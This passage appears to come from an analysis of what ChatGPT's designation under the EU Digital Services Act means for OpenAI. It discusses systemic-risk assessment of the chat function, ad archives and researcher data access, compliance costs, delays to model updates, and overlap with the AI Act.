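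*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function could qualify as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess under Article 34. That would close this gap. The argument seems right, since search and chat share a model and often a conversation, and users may not notice when ChatGPT switches between them, but it is untested. If it fails, a teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot could fall outside the DSA's extra duties because no search took place, and outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk because it does not require an especially capable model.

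Designation will give outsiders more information in any case. OpenAI will have to publish an archive of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT, and researchers will be able to request data on how it chooses and cites sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this with AlgorithmWatch's effort to use the same rules to find out whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Publishers have reason to worry, since Verfassungsblog's article cites an industry figure that people click through to sources from chatbots about 96% less often than from ordinary search.

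The main objections are cost and delay. The same article cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million a year for one large platform to comply with the DSA, though both cover services quite unlike ChatGPT. Before the designation, Bertuzzi reported that it could slow OpenAI's updates to the models behind ChatGPT. Each new model might count as a "critical" change that needs its own assessment, while rivals without a designation could update freely. The delay should be modest if OpenAI starts the assessment during its own testing, because the company does not have to wait for the Commission's answer.

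Designation could also reduce OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. Its models are now part of a designated search engine, so the company can invoke the presumption in Recital 118. The AI Office should accept the presumption only for risks that arise in ChatGPT's search service and that the DSA covers, because OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, and a DSA assessment of ChatGPT would not examine what those customers build.
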